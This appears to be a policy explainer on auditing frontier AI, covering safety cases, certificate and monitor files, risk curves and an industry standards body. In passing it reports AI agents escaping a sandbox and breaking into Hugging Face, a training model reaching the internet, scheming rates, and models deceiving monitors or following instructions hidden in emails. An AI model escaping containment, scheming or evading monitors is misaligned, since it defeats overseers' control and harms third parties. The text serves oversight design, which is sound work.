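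Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, since they don't specify what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but even a justified dismissal can affect audits. Employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less, and the auditor won't know what they left out.

A written access agreement could reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that such agreements specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, and provide for quick, independent mediation of disputes. The agreement could also name the employees who may speak to the auditor and protect them for anything they say within its terms. For certificates, these would include the people who wrote the specification and ran the verifier, because they know about failed runs.

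### Too few people to do the work

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and university researchers often rely on companies for computing power.

Government has the same difficulty. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House official, reports that the administration hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and dismissed him within days. The author, who says he is not speaking for OpenAI, knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience.

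Stricter independence rules make the shortage worse because many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors. This compromise is reasonable for checking a proof, because somebody else can repeat the work, but riskier for judging whether a monitor's missed cases are serious.

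Auditing all three artefacts would require an unusual mix of specialists. Experts in formal verification can read a specification, but few are also experts in drawing random samples or breaking into monitored systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect a lead auditor to hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result.

### Licensed private verifiers or public inspectors

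Private verifiers can pay more and hire faster than a government office, and several firms working in parallel will try different methods. Brundage and colleagues add that a broad pool of auditors avoids a single point of failure. Licensing would give the state some control over these firms. The same paper proposes a public "auditor of auditors" with the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation, modeled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

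Compulsory private audits can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the article by Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they have an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both can be right, depending on what the law requires. A company can meet a requirement to "have an audit" with very little effort, but it has less room to do the minimum if it must let an outsider stage 299 attacks and publish the number caught.

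*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out when public bodies should audit directly. It concludes that this depends on how great the risk is, how sensitive the information is, and how costly it is to verify the company's claims. For advanced AI, it recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model audits, especially audits that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, and tests that only require querying the model.

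Under this division, a private firm could test a statistical certificate, while a public body would help check a proof about a frontier model's weights. Monitors would fall between the two, since measuring the detection rate requires little confidential information but examining an activation probe requires access to the model's internals. The division makes sense for security because fewer organisations would handle the weights, but it would require a lot of work from the state. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

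The United Kingdom has built the technical capacity to test AI models, but it does not always get full access to them. AISI has tested leading models in depth, including Astra, but for Astra it had to rely partly on incomplete summaries of the model's reasoning. In its November report *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

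## What could a governance body require?

A regulator, standards body or large customer with full access to a company's evidence still has to decide what to demand. It can require a process, a measured outcome or a particular artefact. Suppose a driverless cart carries luggage along a fenced track at an airport. A small neural network receives the cart's speed and the measured distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and decides whether to drive or brake.

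| Form of rule | Example for the cart | Easy to check | Easy to game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | The maker must write a procedure for testing the cart and follow it | Whether the procedure and the test records exist | Write an undemanding procedure |
| Outcome | The cart must not touch the obstacle in any of 2,995 staged approaches | The count, if the assessor watches or repeats the test | Stage easy approaches, or test many versions until one passes |
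| Artefact | The maker must supply a formal proof about the network's braking | Whether a proof checker accepts the proof | Prove something easy |

Most current rules for frontier developers require a process. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for mandatory duties and a regulator to enforce them. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and respond to updated standards. None of these duties sets a result that a model has to achieve. Process rules produce documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by Californian and European law and names ISO 42001 among the standards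 behind its approach. An authority can check whether OpenAI follows the document but has to judge separately whether the process is demanding enough.

A process rule is useful even where nobody knows how to measure a risk. It is also the only one of the three that produces a log of failed attempts, which outsiders need to tell whether a good result was luck.

An outcome rule leaves the company free to choose its methods, and an assessor can repeat the measurement. But somebody has to set the threshold, and testing can't confirm very low failure rates.

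Artefact rules are the easiest to satisfy with something useless. A road-image classifier that labels every picture "clear" never changes its answer, so a verifier would certify it as robust for 100% of images. A rule that requires a certain share of images to be certified therefore needs an outcome rule for accuracy beside it. A rule that required a formal proof of every AI system's behaviour would ban all leading language models, even if that was not the intent.

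A body could avoid the ban by leaving certificates optional and requiring anyone who relies on one to file what an outsider needs to check it.

### A safety case for the cart

A certificate supports only part of the decision to let the cart run. The maker needs a safety case to connect the certificate to the rest of that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim, here that the cart will not injure anyone on its fenced track. The argument lists the ways the cart could injure someone and explains why the protection against each is sufficient. Evidence supports the individual steps, and a good safety case also records the remaining doubts.

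One step in the argument is that the cart stops before any stationary obstacle it first detects from more than 5 metres away. That step depends on four further claims:

- The network commands full braking at every measured distance up to 5 metres and every speed up to 4 metres per second.
- The sensor is wrong by at most 0.3 metres.
- Braking begins within 0.1 seconds, during which the cart travels at most 0.4 metres.
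- Full braking reduces the speed by at least 2 metres per second every second, so the cart stops within 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres.

The cart then stops with at least 5 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 4 = 0.3 metres to spare. A formal certificate can support the first claim, but the others need measurements. If rain weakens the brakes to 1.8 metres per second every second, the cart needs 4.4 metres to stop and has only 4.3, so it can hit the obstacle even though the proof is correct. A monitor that measures the brakes every morning would support the last claim for as long as the cart is in service.

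One of the doubts is that someone could step onto the track less than 5 metres ahead. Neither the proof nor the brake monitor covers this case, so the maker needs evidence about the fence.

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller ones until the branches end in references to data. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. The diagram makes a missing step easier to notice. In one published template for frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues found evidence placed directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence was sufficient.

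### Proposals for frontier models

Researchers have been adapting safety cases to frontier models since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace most of this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. Clymer's paper focuses on decisions to release a model and on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl's paper covers a wider range of dangers, such as help with making weapons. AISI has since sketched more specific arguments, including one that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and one that safeguards keep a model under control.

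Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field of safety engineering, object that these proposals mostly justify a finished model. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests such as firing birds at the blades are only part of the evidence that an engine is safe. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

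OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a requirement that would apply earlier than those in most academic proposals. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

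OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during training.
- Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning.
- Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set thresholds at which they stop.
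- Teams should use models from the current training run to attack the sandbox, the isolated environment that confines them.
- Developers should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
- A monitor with a high detection rate should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Most of these are process rules, and an outsider could easily check several of them, such as whether the records can be altered. The main gap is the lack of numbers. The guidelines use the word "high" instead of giving a detection rate, and the developer chooses its own stopping thresholds. They also apply only to training with reinforcement learning, while much of the academic work concentrates on release, so neither covers the whole life of a model.

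OpenAI has since described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which reports that the company has introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI's own organisation, so an outside assessor would still have to repeat some of the work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough but thought that carrying them out in full would put developers far ahead of present practice.

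### When the conclusion comes first

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved, and so may look for evidence that supports that conclusion (confirmation bias). Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases for frontier AI harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

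Feakins and colleagues accept that the danger is real but attribute it to badly done safety cases. They propose basing the argument on a risk assessment that runs throughout development. The developer keeps a log of hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. It removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise makes harm less likely or less severe. It then records the risk that remains and who accepted it. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that lowered a measured rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. In that case, the developer would log the remaining rate and who accepted it.

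This would make it harder to invent reasons afterwards, but it does not remove the motive, because the same company still keeps the log. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That is a weak reason not to use both. A regulator could pay an independent team to write the opposing argument. For the Boeing 737 MAX, such a team might have challenged the assumption that pilots would react quickly. A reader who only checked Boeing's reasoning could easily have accepted that assumption.

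Risk assessment is also difficult for the worst outcomes. Engineers usually combine the probability of harm with its severity, so if the end of humanity counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle would never permit release. Somebody therefore has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable.

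### A certificate file and a monitor file

A rule could require a company to file certain information with every certificate or monitor that a safety case depends on. The two files below contain entries for the company to fill in before the audit, based on the questions an auditor has to ask. They are this reference's own synthesis, not the text of any law or standard.

The table applies the certificate file to the luggage cart and to a language-model agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays a company's invoices. The company buys access to the language model from an outside developer, and a separate, ordinary program sends the payments to the bank.

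| Certificate file | Luggage cart | Invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Full braking at every measured distance up to 5 m | (a) At most €5,000 a day without human approval; (b) pays no fraudulent invoice |
| Operating domain | Up to 4 m/s; stationary obstacles first detected beyond 5 m | (a) Any email; (b) the languages and kinds of invoice in the test |
| Assumptions | Sensor error, delay and braking strength, with a test for each | (a) Every payment goes through the payment program; (b) test invoices resemble real fraud |
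| Proof or sampling plan | A proof that a checker can confirm | (a) A proof about the payment program; (b) 2,995 new fake invoices, none paid |
| Model hash | Network and compiled software | (a) Payment program; (b) language model, if its developer supplies the hash |
| Failed attempts | Violations, timeouts and rejected networks | (a) Failed proofs; (b) every fake invoice paid in any test, for every version |
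| Conditions of expiry | Retraining, a new sensor, braking below 2 m/s² | (a) A change to the payment program; (b) a new model, new instructions or a new type of fraud |

The cart's maker can fill in every entry today. The cart's network is about as simple as the controllers in the 2026 verification contest, and the winning verifier reached a definite result on all of those. The other entries need only ordinary engineering tests.

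For the agent, only the payment limit has a complete file. It caps the loss at €5,000 a day even if a fraudster controls everything the agent does. But if the specification limited each payment instead of the daily total, a fraudster could have the agent pay €50,000 in ten parts, and the proof would still be valid.

The company can fill in the fraud column too, but the result would be weaker. No program can tell from an invoice's text alone whether it is fraudulent, and real fraudsters keep changing their invoices until one gets paid. The hash depends on an outside developer, and the certificate may expire when the next model arrives a few months later.

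| Monitor file | Brake monitor on the cart | Monitor on the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | One full-strength test stop every morning | Share of tasks for which it receives all reasoning and actions |
| Error rates | Weak brakes missed and good brakes rejected, compared with a calibrated instrument | Staged frauds missed; false alarms per 1,000 real invoices |
| Response times | The cart stays parked until someone repairs it | Slowest time from a suspicious action to a blocked payment |
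| Evasion tests | Attempts by staff to bypass the test | Instructions hidden in emails; a model told to avoid the monitor |
| Outages | The cart can't start without the monitor's signal | Hours without a working monitor, and payments made in them |

OpenAI's reports about its own agents suggest which entries in a monitor file a developer could fill in. On coverage, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and its employees' use of its coding agent Codex. Coverage is less complete outside the company. OpenAI describes monitoring in "most" internal and external settings, but a monitor file would require the exact share.

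In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI also ran its new system on the records of the July attack on Hugging Face. The system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This replay is weaker evidence than the September incident because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it expanded the system. A staged attack that the monitoring team had never seen would be a better test.

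Eighteen minutes was quick enough for OpenAI's team to investigate during the training run, but it would be too slow for the invoice agent, because an instant bank transfer takes seconds. The buyer of such a monitor could use the entry to decide how long to hold payments.

The entry for evasion tests goes out of date fastest. OpenAI measured in considerable detail how well Astra could deceive monitors, but a customer who moves to the next model would need new results. Error rates are the hardest entry to fill in honestly, so the file should give separate rates for staged cases and live traffic.

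### Who fixes the specification and the acceptable risk?

Neither file contains a reason why €5,000 a day or one failure in 1,000 is acceptable. If the company sets that number itself, the rule is little better than self-assessment. Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers should decide together how much risk to tolerate, and they point out that which hazards to include is also undecided. For example, a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal might count as a hazard in itself, or only once it could kill thousands of people.

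Legislators answer part of this question when they define the risks a law covers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised version of the Frontier Act, the American bill on testing, also covers catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors. But a law can't list the specifications for every cart and invoice program.

ARIA set aside £3.4 million for this problem in October 2024, as part of its programme on mathematical guarantees. It invited proposals on how representative groups of people could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and how to find a fair compromise when their goals can't be reconciled. It also asked for ways to draw up societal risk curves, which nuclear and aviation authorities already use.

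Such a curve plots F(N), the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. A society might set the limit

F(N) ≤ 0.1 / N

This permits accidents with at least one death once every 10 years, at least 10 deaths once every 100 years, and at least 100 deaths once every 1,000 years. A stricter society might use F(N) ≤ 0.1 / N², which permits accidents with at least 100 deaths only once every 100,000 years. People who prefer the second curve consider one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

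The expected number of deaths per year is the sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, because an accident with three deaths counts once in each of the first three terms. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, the first limit allows about 0.75 deaths a year and the second about 0.16. With the curve, people can discuss acceptable risk as a specific choice, and they have to consider rare disasters separately from common accidents.

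An authority would then have to divide the risk the curve allows among companies. If ten companies each used the whole allowance, accidents would be ten times as frequent as the public had agreed to. The part of the curve that covers rare disasters is also hard to use for frontier AI, because no accident record can confirm that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 years. The authority would again depend on arguments about how the system works. The curve also counts deaths, so it doesn't work for invoice fraud or unfair hiring unless someone replaces deaths with another measure.

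Of the six projects ARIA chose, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads one on combining people's safety preferences. The method of combining preferences can change the result a great deal. Suppose five groups would accept 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 injuries from the airport cart per decade. The average is 2.7 and the median is 1. If the most tolerant group exaggerates its answer to 100, the average rises to about 21 while the median stays at 1, so the median is much harder to manipulate. But it gives the airline's accountants as much influence as the luggage handlers who walk beside the track, so somebody still has to decide who takes part.

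Deliberation would be too slow and expensive to repeat for every product. It makes most sense for a class of products, such as vehicles in places with pedestrians, and for the frontier models that expose nearly everyone to the same risk. The results of the deliberation should be public before any company runs its tests, as Levy and Perl propose.

### Immature methods and easy proofs

A detailed rule could freeze methods that are still changing. Feakins and colleagues, who regard a safety case as a document that must change with the system, raise this objection to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn successful safety arguments into hard standards. The objection is convincing for any rule that names a tool, such as the monitoring of written reasoning. The two files avoid this problem because they specify what a company must disclose and leave the choice of verifier or monitor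 open. They could still become outdated in smaller ways, for instance if a new kind of evidence fits neither file, so the body that issues them should review the entries every year or two.

Another objection is that companies will work on the properties they can prove and neglect more important ones. The invoice agent's owner might advertise a formally verified payment limit and do little about fraudulent payments below it. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, so rewarding proofs would direct attention to small components around the model.

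A regulator can reduce this danger by asking for the list of hazards first and the evidence afterwards. Each file would then name the hazard it addresses, and hazards without a file would be visible. For the cart, the list would show a proof for stationary obstacles and only a fence for people who step out suddenly. A buyer or an inspector could then see that the harder problem exists, though no one would be forced to solve it. The files should not include an overall score, because a company could raise it by adding proofs about trivial properties.

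### Small firms and secrets

The files would cost the cart's maker little. If a staged approach takes a minute, 2,995 of them would take about 50 hours, and a verifier can probably check the network in minutes. Most of the money would go to outside assessors. A small company could not afford even the lowest level of frontier audit for every product.

The same burden should therefore not apply to everyone. A regulator could scale the evidence it requires to the harm a failure can cause, as aviation authorities do. It could also require the developer of a language model to file the entries that only the developer can know, such as the model's hash and the results of evasion tests. A small company that builds an invoice agent would refer to that file and add only its own payment program, instructions and tests. Otherwise, hundreds of customers would have to repeat the same tests with less access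 than the developer has.

Secrecy is a harder problem for monitors than for certificates, because a list of the attacks that got past a monitor would help the next attacker, while a model's published hash reveals nothing useful about its weights. The regulator and the assessor should get the full file, and the public version should give the coverage, the error rates and the date of the last evasion tests. An ARIA-funded project led by researchers in Birmingham and Germany studies how to verify AI safety without revealing private information, which might eventually reduce how much assessors have to see.

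Companies may also leave things out if they expect the authorities to use the file against them. Piper Alderman notes that Australia's announcement doesn't address limits on how the government may use information from incident reports. A separate Australian review, which followed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into a government health website, recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents and near misses. Such protection is reasonable for an honest list of failed tests, but it should not extend to a company that knew about a dangerous failure and released the product anyway.

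### Standards written by the regulated

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in mid-September 2026. Eleven days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three were working on the body Demis Hassabis had proposed.

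The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, set qualifications for independent auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. It could therefore influence nearly every entry in the two files, as well as who checks them.

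Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the American brokers' self-regulator, but unlike that body, SAFA would not be supervised by the government. The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. She also notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

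The companies are worth involving because they have seen more failures of frontier models than anyone else and know which tests a model can recognise. Hassabis also argues that industry would have to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and highly paid specialists.

The objections concern power over competitors and over the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reports. Cohere competes with them, but his question about who writes the rules is still fair. If SAFA required every developer to pay for a test that costs several million dollars, its founders could afford it more easily than Cohere. SAFA could also set a lenient requirement, such as a detection rate that its founders' monitors already meet. Senator Bernie Sanders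 wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination because his company holds that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says Congress should pass mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities. If Congress did, SAFA's standards could supply the law's technical detail, much as harmonised standards do in Europe. The standards would then have far more force, and the public would have a stronger claim to help write them.

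NIST is the obvious public alternative in the United States. It currently works on frontier AI through the federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Asianet Newsable, members of SAFA's working group disagree about whether SAFA should run its own tests alongside CAISI, and some believe CAISI lacks the resources to test thoroughly. ETV Bharat reports similar industry doubts about CAISI's expertise and funding. If these doubts are justified, they support giving CAISI more money and staff at least as much as they support a private substitute.

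The work could also be split between companies and a public body. Companies would help write the test methods, because they know how monitors fail and how to stage a realistic attack. The public body would decide which hazards to cover, what failure rates to accept and what qualifications auditors need, and would publish its reasons. Companies would still influence those decisions through lobbying and the data they supply, but they could not approve the standards they have to meet.
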